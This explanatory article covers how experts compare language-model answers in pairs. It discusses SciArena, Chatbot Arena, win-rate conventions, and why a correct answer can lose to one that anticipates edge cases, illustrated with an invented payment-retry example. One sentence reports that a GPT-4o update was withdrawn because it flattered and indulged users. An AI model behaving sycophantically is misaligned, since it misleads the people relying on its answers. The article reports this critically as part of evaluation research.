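# How experts compare language-model answers to technical questions, and why a correct answer can lose

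## What expert pairwise grading is and what it measures

Expert pairwise grading is a way of evaluating language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A specialist reads two answers to the same question and decides which is better, a judgement called a pairwise comparison. *Which Prompts Make The Difference* (2023) traces the format to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who worked on comparative judgement in the 1920s. Evaluators now use it mostly for questions with no single right answer, such as an engineer's question about how to design a system or why a machine keeps failing.

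*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a public site of the same name where researchers put questions to language models and compare the answers. A researcher types a question, such as which open-source tools are most widely adopted for forecasting load in cloud systems. The site screens the question for harmful content, searches an index of scientific papers, and gives the thirty most relevant passages to two models drawn at random from its pool. Each model writes an answer with citations, and another model makes the formatting consistent so that bold type and bullet points do not sway the reader. The researcher reads the answers side by side, labelled A and B, then votes for A, B, a tie or "both bad", and may add a written reason.

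In the load-forecasting case, both answers named the same three products. One also included a long-standing monitoring tool and recent deep-learning code, and Zhao and colleagues, analysing the pair afterwards, credited it with more comprehensive coverage. Across SciArena as a whole, researchers cast 20,832 votes: 9,107 for A, 9,392 for B, 1,746 ties and 587 for "both bad". SciArena borrowed its method from Chatbot Arena, a general-purpose site that shows the models' names only after the vote, so that voters cannot be swayed by a model's reputation.

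### Who votes, and what the votes are for

Here, an expert is a grader with training or work experience in the field of the question. The requirements vary between evaluations. SciArena's first 102 researchers had each written at least two peer-reviewed publications and completed an hour of training. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of models on professional work, required at least four years in the occupation and recruited people with fourteen on average. A crowd worker takes small paid tasks from an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and doesn't need to know anything about the subject. An ordinary user votes unpaid on answers to their own question. They know what they wanted from the answer better than any hired expert does, but often can't check the answer they got.

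How much the grader's expertise matters seems to depend on the question. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Chatbot Arena* that ordinary users' votes agreed well with those of expert raters on the general range of questions people ask a chatbot. Citations in technical answers are harder to judge. Zhao and colleagues compared researchers' votes on SciArena with votes from Search Arena, a site where the public compares answers that cite web sources. The public favoured answers with more citations even when the citations had nothing to do with the claims, while the researchers rewarded citations that supported the text and penalised those that did not. The two sites attract different questions, so expertise may not account for the whole gap. Expertise is also narrow. When three of the SciArena team reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community, they could not judge 17 because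 they did not know the material.

The votes are used beyond the sites that collect them. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, publishes a ranking based on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns many pairwise votes into one strength score per system. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of that ranking, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late November 2026, seven points ahead of another Gemini model, and notes that the scores reflect users' preferences and do not test absolute ability. According to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons by June, and AI laboratories were paying for analysis of them. Companies also look at side-by-side preferences before a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that users in small trials liked an update to the GPT-4o model,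 but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company launched it anyway and withdrew it within days because it flattered and indulged people. Developers also train models to produce more of the kind of answer that people chose, so graders' habits can carry over into the next model.

### Comparing answers and marking them singly

Graders could instead mark each answer alone, say from one to five. This works when they have an answer key, but Chiang and colleagues point out that for many complex tasks a definitive key is hard to establish and sometimes unattainable. Without one, a mark depends on each grader's own idea of what deserves a four. They chose comparison for Chatbot Arena because they saw little hope of getting many different people to apply one rubric, a written list of criteria, consistently. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a study of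 how people rate conversations with dialogue systems, raises the same problem of consistency for a single grader. A score is meaningful only if the grader holds the same standard from the first item to the last, whereas choosing between two items shown together doesn't require remembering a standard.

Standards do in fact move. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 blind votes that users of Chatbot Arena cast between May 2023 and August 2024, keeping only pairs of models that stayed unchanged throughout. Their account of a vote is simple enough to write down. The voter perceives answer A as having quality *q*<sub>A</sub> and answer B as having quality *q*<sub>B</sub>, and also carries a threshold *r*, the least quality they will accept. Then:

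- the voter rejects both answers if max(*q*<sub>A</sub>, *q*<sub>B</sub>) < *r*;
- otherwise the voter prefers A if *q*<sub>A</sub> > *q*<sub>B</sub>, and B if the reverse holds.

The threshold determines whether either answer passes, not which of the two is better. In fourteen pairs of models that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, although the models were the same. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend over 2024. Users had become harder to please but hadn't changed their minds about which model was better. Chen and colleagues studied the general public, and specialists may have steadier standards, but an engineer's idea of "acceptable" would probably also change after years of reading better and better answers.

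The same two lines show that *r* plays no part in the choice between A and B, so a win alone cannot show that the winner is good enough. Two sets of instructions for isolating a high-voltage cabinet might both be dangerous, and a grader who had to choose would still pick one of them.

A loss is just as hard to interpret. Patwardhan and colleagues took work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human professional's and had other experts rate each piece on its own. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable but the human's was better, for example because it gave more helpful detail. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with "catastrophic" making up roughly 3% of all ratings. In another 23%, the second expert thought the model's version was better. The original comparison had counted all of these equally as losses, so it didn't show how many were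 catastrophic, which matters a great deal when deciding whether to let a model answer customers unsupervised.

Comparison is also less steady than single scoring in some respects. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) tested both methods on synthetic and real data. Single scores gave the more reliable overall ranking, though they could underrate a strong model that made rare but serious errors. Comparisons were good at identifying strong models among the low scorers, particularly where quality is hard to define, but needed more votes when ties were frequent. The single scores came from automatic metrics, so the findings apply more to the statistics of the two methods than to the habits of human graders. *Pairwise or Pointwise* (2025) tested model judges, which are language models that grade in place of people, by adding distracting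 features to the answers. The distractions reversed many more verdicts under comparison than under single scoring. When two answers were equally good, their single scores tended to be equal, as they should be. Human experts may resist such distractions better, but they also see the differences between answers directly when they compare them.

Some evaluators therefore ask graders both to compare answers and to rate individual ones. A "both bad" button adds a rough quality rating to the comparison, and a grader can then rate the winner separately.

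### Win rates, ties and forced choices

The results of many comparisons are usually summarised as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders preferred a system's answer. This rate depends on how ties are counted. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (2026) provides a small example from health, involving the short questionnaires that researchers send people during their daily lives. In 22 comparisons, expert review favoured a hybrid system 15 times and the original 5 times, with 2 ties. The hybrid's win rate is 68% if only outright wins count, 73% if each tie counts as half a win, 75% if ties are excluded, and 77% if ties count as wins. All four are valid, but a reader needs to know which one is being reported. The best-known GDPval figure, 47.6% for the Claude Opus 4.1 model against human professionals, counts both wins and ties.

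A forced choice is a comparison in which the grader may not declare a tie. *DeepSpecs* (2025) used this format for questions about 5G mobile networks, requiring its model judge to finish with "Answer A" or "Answer B". If two answers are equally sound, the grader still has to pick one, and may do so because of tone or length, or for almost no reason. Allowing ties avoids these invented differences, but reaching a firm ranking then takes more comparisons.

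### What "better" can mean

When both answers are correct, the grader must be choosing on something other than correctness. Suppose a developer asks how to speed up searches by customer in a large, busy table of orders in a PostgreSQL database, and how to tell whether the fix worked.

An answer is factually correct if all its statements are true. The answer "Create an index on the customer column", followed by the one-line command, is fully correct but offers very little else. An index is a lookup structure that saves the database from reading every row, and adding one is sound advice here.

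Completeness is whether the grader thinks an answer covers everything the question needs. The one-line answer doesn't address the second half of the question. A complete answer would add the EXPLAIN command, which shows how the database plans to run a search, including whether it will use the new index.

Depth is how far an answer explains mechanisms, conditions and trade-offs beyond the direct reply. For example, the ordinary command for building an index blocks all changes to the table until it finishes, so on a large table the shop may be unable to take orders for some time. Adding the keyword CONCURRENTLY lets orders continue, but the build scans the table twice and takes longer. An answer that explains this lets the developer choose between the two.

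Foresight is naming and handling edge cases and later problems that the asker did not mention. An edge case is a less common situation in which the usual advice fails or needs changing. Here, the CONCURRENTLY variant cannot run inside a transaction (a group of changes that succeed or fail together), and many deployment tools automatically wrap database changes in one. If the build fails halfway, it also leaves behind an invalid index that doesn't speed up any queries but slows every new order until someone removes it. The developer did not ask about these problems but may well run into them.

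Practical usefulness is whether the asker could act on the answer as written, in their own circumstances. For the developer, that means having the exact commands in a workable order, including the setting that stops the deployment tool from opening a transaction. An answer can explain database locking well and still lack practical usefulness because it omits the commands.

The boundaries between these qualities are unclear. A grader who has seen a shop stop taking orders will probably treat the missing warning about blocking as a lack of completeness. Grading schemes also define the categories differently. *Mind the Gap* (2026), in which a model judge compares replies to technical support tickets, has separate verdicts for actionability, for completeness (root cause, context and next steps) and for which reply one would rather send to the customer. *DeepSpecs* has two criteria, accuracy and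 the helpfulness of the explanation, but counts omissions under accuracy, so an answer with no false statements can still be judged less accurate.

The answers that graders reject support this distinction. Zhao and colleagues examined 100 SciArena comparisons in which either both answers had failed or one of the three top-ranked models had lost to a lower-ranked one, and sorted the common faults into five types. Two of these, contradicting the cited papers and misunderstanding a technical term, involve getting something wrong. The other three can occur even when every sentence is true. An answer can miss the question, lack a logical order, or lack detail, by which they meant giving the main points without the necessary mechanisms, context, examples and quantities.

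## Why a correct answer can lose to one that anticipates problems

Even when neither answer to a technical question contains a false statement, an expert may clearly prefer the one that prepares the asker for problems. There are three possible reasons. Since both answers are correct, the expert has to choose between them based on other qualities. Advice that works in the usual case may fail in a situation the asker didn't mention. And an expert who imagines using an answer takes into account the work it leaves undone.

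### How the mechanisms work

A little algebra shows why correctness drops out. Suppose a grader gives correctness a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and gives the remaining weight to everything else, such as depth and foresight. If *c* is an answer's correctness and *e* its score on everything else, its perceived quality is *q* = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*e*. The gap between two answers is then:

*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub> = *w*(*c*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>) + (1 − *w*)(*e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub>)

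When both answers are correct, the first term is zero, and the answer with the higher *e* wins. This holds whether the grader gives correctness a tenth of the weight or nine tenths, so a vote for the deeper answer doesn't show that the grader cares little about truth. Real graders don't add up scores like this, but the same logic applies to them. The first term is also zero when a grader wrongly believes both answers are correct, so an error that the grader misses doesn't count against the answer.

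Technical advice nearly always depends on conditions, so an answer that leaves them out can cause harm even if every statement in it is true. "Create an index on the customer column" is good advice for a table with little traffic, but it can stop a busy shop from taking orders. A developer who follows it without a warning can end up with the same stalled shop as one who was wrongly told that customers wouldn't notice.

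People seldom list these conditions when they ask a question. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025), a paper about questions people ask of data tables, observes that users naturally omit what they expect a cooperative system to infer. Other details are missing because the person asking doesn't know they matter. Experts are used to filling such gaps. Freeman, Ruparel and Vardoulakis interviewed 26 experts from several fields about the questions they get from non-experts, and found three habits: asking for details when a request is too broad, widening a question that is too narrow, and reframing one that doesn't express the real need. Experts who work this way would probably look for the same habits in a written answer.

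Leaving work unfinished counts against an answer even if nothing goes wrong. An expert reading the one-line advice about the index has done the rest of the job before and knows roughly how long it will take, while a beginner may see only a short, clear answer.

### A payment that must not go through twice

This example is invented, including both answers and all the numbers. A developer asks how to retry a payment request without charging the customer twice. The customer's app sends a payment request to the shop's server, which asks a payment provider to charge the card. Then the connection drops, and the app has no confirmation that the payment went through. If it retries, the customer may pay twice, but if it gives up, the shop may not get paid.

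In Answer A, the app sends a unique key with each payment, and the server stores the result under that key and returns it whenever the same key comes back. Answer B includes the same steps and adds two. The server reserves the key in its database before charging the card, so a second request with that key can't start another charge. After a crash, the server checks the provider's record of the payment before trying again.

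| Situation | Share | Result with Answer A | Result with Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry: the first request finished, but the reply got lost | 90% | One charge | One charge |
| Simultaneous requests: the second arrives while the first is still running | 6% | Two charges, as there is no stored result yet | One charge |
| Crash: the server stops after charging but before storing the result | 3% | Two charges | One charge |
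| Reused key: the app sends an old key with a different amount | 1% | The new amount goes uncharged | The new amount goes uncharged |

Answer A is close to what Stripe, a payment company, does. Its documentation page *Idempotent requests* explains that version 1 of the company's programming interface saves the first response under each key and returns it to later requests with the same key. (An operation is "idempotent" if it has the same effect however many times it runs.) The page also has separate rules for simultaneous requests and for requests whose details have changed.

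The other situations in the table also occur in practice, although their shares are made up. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, recommends a different response to each kind of repeat. A plain retry should get a response consistent with the completed request. A request that arrives while the first is still running should get a "conflict" error, and a key reused with different contents should get a different error. *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres*, an article by the software engineer Brandur Leach, covers a server that crashes while waiting for Stripe to reply. In his solution, which differs slightly from Answer B's, the server sends Stripe a key of its own so that repeating the call can't cause a second charge.

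Answer A covers 90% of the situations and Answer B covers 99%. Suppose the developer meets one of the four, with the chances in the table, that Answer B takes two more minutes to read, and that a failure costs *L* minutes to put right. The expected costs, in minutes, are:

- Answer A: 0.10 × *L*
- Answer B: 2 + 0.01 × *L*

If a failure takes up 50 minutes, the reader loses an average of 5.0 minutes with Answer A and 2.5 with Answer B, so B, the longer answer, is better. If a failure takes up 10 minutes, the averages are 1.0 and 2.1, so the shorter answer is better. The two are equal when 0.09 × *L* = 2, where *L* is the number of minutes a failure takes up, so *L* is about 22. More generally, extra material is worth reading when it takes less time to read than it saves on average by preventing failures.

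Two experts could agree on every technical fact and still prefer different answers because they imagine different situations. One might picture a test system where a duplicate charge takes ten minutes to reverse, while the other pictures a busy shop with angry customers on the phone.

The two additions in Answer B can be judged separately. If each takes a minute to read, reserving the key is worth including when a failure wastes more than about 17 minutes (1 ÷ 0.06), and the crash check when it wastes more than about 33 (1 ÷ 0.03). Between those two figures, the best answer would include only the first addition. If a failure wastes 50 minutes, a sentence about reused keys, which neither answer has, would save 30 seconds on average, so it would be worth adding if the developer could read it in less time than that.

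The calculation so far assumes a single repeated request, but a live shop keeps receiving them, while the developer only has to read the answer once. Over 20 independent repeats, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.90<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%, with Answer A and 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%, with Answer B. Leach makes a similar point about scale, saying that such problems happen occasionally at thousands of calls a day and constantly at millions. Testing may not reveal them beforehand. Tyagi (2026), in *The Phantom Write Problem*, drew on twelve incidents in live systems to describe safeguards against repeated requests that passed their tests and then silently corrupted data. One engineer's selection of incidents can't show how common this is, but it shows that code can look finished when it handles only the usual case.

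Both answers also leave the developer to decide how long to keep the keys. Stripe may delete them once they are at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new. Leach suggests keeping them for about 72 hours, so that if a faulty release breaks many payments on a Friday, the keys are still there when someone can fix the problem on Monday. An expert who has dealt with a failure like this might well prefer an answer that mentions how long to keep the keys.

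### What an expert's silence implies

The standard account of how much an answer should contain comes from the philosophy of language. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) treated conversation as a joint activity with a shared purpose and set out maxims that cooperative speakers normally follow. His maxim of quantity is to be as informative as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more. His example is helping someone mend a car. If they need four screws, they expect you to hand them four, not two or six.

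How much information is enough depends on the purpose of the exchange, which may go beyond the words of the question. The developer wants to charge each customer once, so a sufficient answer may need to warn about simultaneous requests even though nobody asked about them. Grice also considered treating truthfulness as special, with the other maxims applying only once a speaker has avoided saying anything they believe to be false. Expert graders do something similar when they compare two correct answers on other qualities.

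Computer scientists later built on these maxims in a field called cooperative answering, which studies how a system can supply information that people need but haven't requested. Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, in *Living Up to Expectations*, argued that a truthful and informative reply is necessary but not sufficient. If the system has reason to believe that its reply would mislead, it must add something to block the false conclusion. They were particularly concerned with what people infer from an expert's silence:

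1. The asker believes that an expert who knew of a problem would mention it.
2. The expert mentions no problem.
3. The asker concludes that there isn't one.

Their main example is a student who asks how to drop a course. The stated goal is to leave the course, but the intended goal is probably to avoid failing it. If the student can still drop it but the record will show a withdrawal while failing, an adviser who only explained the procedure would be truthful but leave the student no better off. A full reply also warns that the student will still fail. If there is a better way, such as taking extra time to finish the work, the adviser should mention it, because the student would otherwise assume that none exists. If the deadline has passed, the adviser should not only say "You can't" but also suggest an alternative, such as auditing the course, or say that they looked for one and found nothing.

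Joshi and colleagues distinguished misleading omissions from merely unhelpful ones. A railway clerk who names a train's track but not its departure time is unhelpful, because the traveller has to find out the time elsewhere, but the omission doesn't lead the traveller to believe anything false. In the payment example, leaving out how long to keep the keys creates similar extra work for the developer. Not mentioning simultaneous requests is worse, because the developer may take the omission to mean that the code is safe.

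How much to add to a correct answer depends on the person asking. Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker (1992), in *An Overview of Cooperative Answering*, took Grice's maxims to require an answer that is correct, useful and not misleading. In one of their examples, someone who believes that most associate professors have tenure, a permanent post, asks whether Sam is an associate professor. The cooperative reply is "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure." Someone who only wanted to address a letter to Sam would need just the "yes".

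This research explains why a fuller answer can be better, but it was mostly about designing systems, and the arguments above don't measure what people prefer. Joshi and colleagues also assumed that the system could work out the asker's goal, which is often the hardest part.

Experiments suggest that people answer in this way. Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, asked people to imagine, for example, working in a café that had iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay when a customer asked for iced tea. The most common kind of reply offered only the closest substitute, in this case the iced coffee. In a second experiment, the same options appeared in two different stories, and people changed their suggestions to suit the customer's goal. A third of the replies offered only the option that best served that goal. Just 8% offered no alternative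 or other help, and 3% listed everything available. GPT-3, an early language model, listed everything in 42% of its replies when it had no example to follow.

The experiment's scenes were simple, and GPT-3 is long out of date. But the people in the experiment were being selective, and so is an engineer who mentions the two failures most likely to affect a particular developer. Listing every conceivable failure takes no such judgement and leaves the developer to sort through the list.

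### Edge cases in engineering benchmarks

Some engineering benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, treat this kind of anticipation as part of what makes a question hard. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, used a language model to generate 57,750 questions with reference answers across nine engineering fields. They divided the questions into undergraduate, graduate and professional tiers. Higher tiers can involve harder mathematics, but they also require more attention to assumptions, exceptions and consequences:

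| Task | Undergraduate | Graduate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define a term | Key properties | Scope and limits | When it matters, when it doesn't, and common pitfalls |
| Compare options | Clear criteria | Assumptions under which the ranking would change | Risks and constraints, with a defensible recommendation |
| Find a fault | A plausible cause and a next step | Several possible causes and tests to tell them apart | Safety first, with a point at which to stop work |
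| Write code | Correct basic logic | Edge cases and tests | Defences against bad input, and practical constraints |

Naser and colleagues tested seven models and had three model judges score the answers from one to five. GPT-5, the strongest of the seven, lost only 0.06 points between the undergraduate and graduate tiers, while the models with seven or eight billion parameters lost about 0.3. Professional questions were easier than graduate ones, although they are the most demanding in practical terms. The difficulty of the graduate tier may therefore come as much from its derivations as from its edge cases. The judges gave one overall score for accuracy and explanation, so the results don't show how much an answer gained by naming an exception.

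Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues (2025) applied a similar expectation when marking answers in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks*. They wrote more than 100 questions. Many were about a real production line that primes, foams and trims glass, and one set was about the unstated intentions behind a product's design. An incorrect answer scored 0, a partly correct one at the level of a junior engineer scored 0.5, and a comprehensive and accurate analysis worthy of a senior engineer scored 1. They asked each question several times and counted only the worst response, because engineers need reliable systems.

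Under that scheme, avoiding errors isn't enough for full marks. But the middle score seems to cover both incomplete and partly wrong answers, so it can't show how much a narrow but fully correct answer would lose. Both benchmarks reflect what their designers expect of a good engineering answer, which may differ from what engineers choose when they compare two answers.

### When the shorter answer should win

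Extra material always takes time to read, and in the payment example that alone makes Answer A better when failures do little harm. Graders can also favour length for its own sake, so a win for the longer answer doesn't prove that the extra material was worth including. Grice doubted whether the second half of his maxim was necessary, since giving too much information might merely waste time. He also saw that extra information could raise side issues, or mislead listeners who assume it must have a point.

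The added cases may be too rare to be worth covering. If plain retries made up 99% of the situations and Answer B raised the coverage to 99.9%, a failure would have to waste about 222 minutes, nearly four hours, to justify the extra two minutes. In *Simple internal idempotency by ID*, Leach describes a team that faced a similar choice. Two of its internal services needed a safe way to retry failed operations, and the normal method was a full system of keys. Because the team handled far fewer calls than Stripe, it didn't want to build that much infrastructure for a rare problem and looked for something simpler. Even in his long article on keys, Leach recommends a far easier method to anyone whose requests change only their own database. An expert grading answers for such a reader should prefer the simpler advice.

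A wrong caveat can do more harm than a missing one. If each failure takes 50 minutes, Answer B is ahead by 2.5 minutes. Suppose it also contained a mistaken warning that had a 5% chance of causing the developer an hour of unnecessary work. That would add three minutes on average, putting Answer A ahead. Strictly speaking, Answer B would no longer be correct, but a grader who missed the error would still judge both answers correct and might even give Answer B credit for the warning.

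Longer answers are more likely to contain an error because they make more claims. If each statement independently has a 98% chance of being true, an answer with five statements is entirely true about 90% of the time, and one with twenty about 67% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes how conversational maxims can conflict, forcing a speaker to choose between saying less than the listener wants and saying something without enough evidence. Caveats are especially likely to be wrong because they often depend on details that change. In version 1 of Stripe's interface, a retry with the same key returns the saved response even if it was a server error. In version 2, Stripe tries to complete the failed work where possible. A warning that retrying will only repeat the error is therefore correct for version 1 but not for version 2.

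Extra material can also bury the main reply. At 50 minutes per failure, Answer B's additional coverage is worth 4.5 minutes, so a rambling version of it that took five minutes longer to read than Answer A would lose, even with all the same facts. Order also matters. Joshi and colleagues imagine a driver who asks how to reach a place by the expressway, and an expert who knows that another road is faster. If the expert gives only the directions for the other road, the driver may think they are for the expressway, so the expert has to say first that this is a different and better route.

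Often the extra material can be shortened without losing its point. Gaasterland and colleagues note that when a database answers a query with a table too large to read, a short general statement can be just as informative and much easier to understand. Answer B's additions would fit into one sentence: "Reserve the key before charging, and if a reserved key has no result, check with the provider before trying again." That takes a few seconds to read, so it would be worth including even if a failure wasted only ten minutes.

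Sometimes the reader has asked for a quick fix. A developer who is about to demonstrate a prototype with test cards is not harmed if a card is charged twice. A payments engineer who has forgotten one detail may already reserve keys and check for crashes, and so does not need the additional coverage. Answer A should win in both cases. A brief warning about a serious danger can still be worth including. If it takes five seconds to read and prevents a failure that would waste an eight-hour working day, it saves time on average whenever the chance of that failure is more than about one in 6,000.

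## What experts say decided their choices

As the payment example shows, an expert can have good reason to prefer the fuller of two correct answers. To find out whether experts choose for that reason, researchers ask them to explain their choices in writing. The researchers then sort the reasons by theme (called coding) and count how often each theme comes up. The counts suggest that experts do look for what an answer leaves out, but provide much less evidence about whether they reward warnings that nobody asked for.

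### Reasons from seven fields

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) made an early count of this kind in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. It is partly out of date because they tested GPT-3. They hired thirteen people with at least a bachelor's degree in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, history or technology. Each expert read Reddit questions with two answers each, chose the better answer and explained why in a paragraph, taking 15 to 30 minutes per question. They made 260 judgements of 140 pairs in total. In 75 of the pairs, GPT-3 had written one answer and a Reddit user the other. Reddit users had written both answers in the rest.

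Xu and colleagues coded 50 of the experts' reasons and, for comparison, 50 comments that crowd workers had written about WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web before answering. Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Experts named completeness as a deciding factor 12 times and crowd workers 6 times, while crowd workers were far more likely to decide on conciseness or specific detail. But the most common deciding factor in both groups was how easy the answer was to understand.

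One question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The first answer gave a hormonal cause and an environmental one, while the second gave a single theory about tension in the scalp. The expert chose the first because it covered more causes, but pointed out that both had missed genetics. A reader who didn't know that genetics was a cause could have compared the answers with each other, but not with a complete answer.

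Accuracy and ease of understanding sometimes led experts to different choices. Two physics experts compared explanations of how a loudspeaker plays several frequencies at once. One rejected an analogy with ocean waves because sound waves move differently, and the other chose it because it was easy to picture.

The contrast between experts and crowd workers is less clear than it appears from the counts. The experts' form listed points to compare, including factual errors and whether each answer covered every part of the question, so it partly prompted what they wrote. The crowd workers' comments were optional, concerned different questions and were shorter (46 words on average, against 174 for the experts), so they had less room for reasons. The numbers are also small. If the two groups were alike, a gap as wide as 12 against 6 would turn up by chance more than one time in ten, though a gap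 as wide as the one in factuality, 36 against 20, would do so much less often. The study is even weaker evidence about engineers, because it had only one technology expert, who made 20 of the 260 judgements.

### Reasons from software work

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger collection, with more than 40,000 comparisons of model answers, each with short written reasons. Annotators who had worked as software engineers judged the coding questions, and annotators with relevant degrees judged those on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Wang and colleagues counted keywords in the reasons and found words linked to correctness, such as "accurate", in 55.1% of those for coding questions and 62.4% of those for STEM questions, compared with 49.4% overall. Words about length appeared in 38.0% of the coding reasons.

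These figures show that correctness matters to people with technical training, but not what decides a choice between two correct answers. The pairs came from seventeen models of very different strength, so many pairs probably included a wrong answer. The keyword list also misses any reason phrased in other words.

The instructions also shaped the reasons annotators gave. Wang and colleagues told annotators to put overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness together, then clarity. An answer that left out important information lost marks for correctness, while "relevant additional explanations" counted towards clarity. If two answers seemed tied, annotators were to lean slightly towards the shorter one. Under these rules, an annotator who liked an unrequested warning might have called the answer "clearer", "more complete" or "more helpful", while one who thought the warning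 irrelevant could have marked the answer down for it.

Working engineers also record reasons when they reject code. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which a maintainer either merges or closes. In studies of pull requests written by AI agents, the recorded reasons for rejection are seldom about the quality of the work. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), technical problems account for only 4.4% of rejections. For *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), two researchers each read the discussions of 306 rejected fixes. The most common reason was long inactivity, at 17.3%. Incorrect fixes made up 5.6% and unsuitable approaches 2.6%.

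Maintainers often reject pull requests without giving a reason. According to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers closed most of the requests they had marked as "slop" without comment or review. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found much the same for security changes, where most rejections came without feedback or through inactivity. The other rejections were mainly for bugs, design flaws and missing tests. Of these reasons, missing tests come closest to a complaint about foresight, because programmers use tests to show that unusual cases work, but failed or inadequate tests explained only 4.1% of rejections.

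Maintainers don't have to explain their decisions, and a request can be closed out of neglect before anyone examines it, so these records don't show that engineers care little about edge cases. Maintainers can also approve changes without explanation. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) describes changes that maintainers merged without visible discussion even though a security scanner had raised warnings about them.

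Code reviewers also usually know who wrote the code, and this affects how much explanation they want. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. They were less willing when an AI had written it. The difference was largest for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. For those changes, 146 reviewers rated the AI's work lower than a human's, and 21 rated it higher. The difference showed no sign of varying with reviewing experience. A grader comparing two model answers blind has no such cue, so reasons from code review may not carry over.

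### Noticing what is missing

Aerospace research provides stronger evidence that specialists look for omissions. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center who had 10 to 45 years of experience. Each chose three papers they had written and asked a system built on Mixtral, an older open model, twelve questions about them. They then thought aloud as they read the answers for the first time. They first commented on whatever struck them, then worked through a 34-question checklist of possible faults.

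All ten experts complained about incomplete answers before they saw the checklist. Eight said that an answer had missed the main point, and eight said that one lacked details. Lack of detail was also a common fault among SciArena's losing answers. The ten experts were judging single answers, not choosing between two, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues' category of "correct but incomplete" describes a kind of answer that can lose a comparison.

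At an earlier stage of the project, for example, an expert asked how the researchers had tested some microphones before using them in the field. The system correctly listed four measurements: sensitivity, frequency response, harmonic distortion and background noise. It left out the calibration frequency and sound pressure, the equipment and the test conditions. The experts said that the performance figures depend on these details, so a reader who knew only the names of the measurements would be misled.

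At the same stage, two of the experts and a language-model developer separately labelled the faults in 68 answers. They produced 49 kinds of label, of which 20 were shared, 15 came only from the experts and 14 only from the developer. The developer focused on how well the system extracted information and handled different formats, while the experts paid more attention to scholarly quality and to whether an answer would mislead someone. Both sides noticed that an answer about early microphone trials had left something out, but only the expert could name the missing test and explain that the team had learned from it most of what they later used to improve the equipment.

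*Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981) suggests why. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked advanced physics students and beginners to sort textbook problems. The beginners tended to sort them by visible features, such as springs or slopes, while the advanced students sorted them by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy.

An engineer who recognises the payment question as a problem of repeated requests may likewise immediately think of the failures that come with it, and notice if an answer leaves them out. A beginner has to rely on the words on the page, which don't show what is missing. The physics study tested how people sort problems, not whether they spot omissions, so applying it here goes beyond its result.

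The NASA experts were also unusually well placed to spot gaps because they had written the papers. Some of them worried that other readers wouldn't realise when an answer had ignored an important section. An engineer grading advice about an unfamiliar machine is more like those other readers and may miss such gaps too.

The system often invented parts of its citations, such as journal names or page numbers. Only one of the ten experts pointed this out unprompted, but eight did when they had the checklist. So when an expert leaves a fault out of their written reasons, they may simply not have thought to check for it, and may have taken it seriously if they had.

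The experts also disagreed about how much an answer should include. Some wanted comprehensive technical detail, while others called the same amount verbose and preferred a summary. Eight of the ten complained about wordiness before seeing the checklist, and eight complained about missing details.

### Applying knowledge to the case

Two studies from law help explain what experts mean when they say an answer lacks something. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had seven members of a law faculty mark 189 answers by three models to questions from the written exam. The models were given the question alone, the question with sample answers to other questions, or the question with both the samples and the text of the relevant statutes. The markers could add comments, and did so for 104 answers.

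| Complaint in the comments | Question alone | With sample answers | With samples and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable format, such as fragments in bullet points | 10 of 36 (28%) | 2 of 32 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Missing or wrong statutes | Not reported | 11 of 32 (34%) | 6 of 36 (17%) |
| Weak application of the law to the facts | 13 of 36 (36%) | 10 of 32 (31%) | 10 of 36 (28%) |

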